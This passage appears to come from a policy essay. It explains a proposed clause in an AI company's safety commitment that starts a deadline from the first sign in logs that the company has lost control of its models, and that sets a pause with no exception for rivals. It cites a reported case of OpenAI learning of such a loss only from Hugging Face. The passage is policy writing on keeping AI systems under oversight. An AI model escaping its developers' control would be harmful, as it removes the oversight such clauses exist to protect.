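The deadline runs from the first sign in the logs, so a company that doesn't read its logs would be in breach. I chose that starting point because OpenAI says it learned only from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its models. The clause has no exception for rivals, since a pause that ends when the company fixes a fault should cost much less than an open-ended one. The clause covers far less than the sentence it replaces, which could apply to any danger, so a company might keep both, with the old sentence as a statement of intent.
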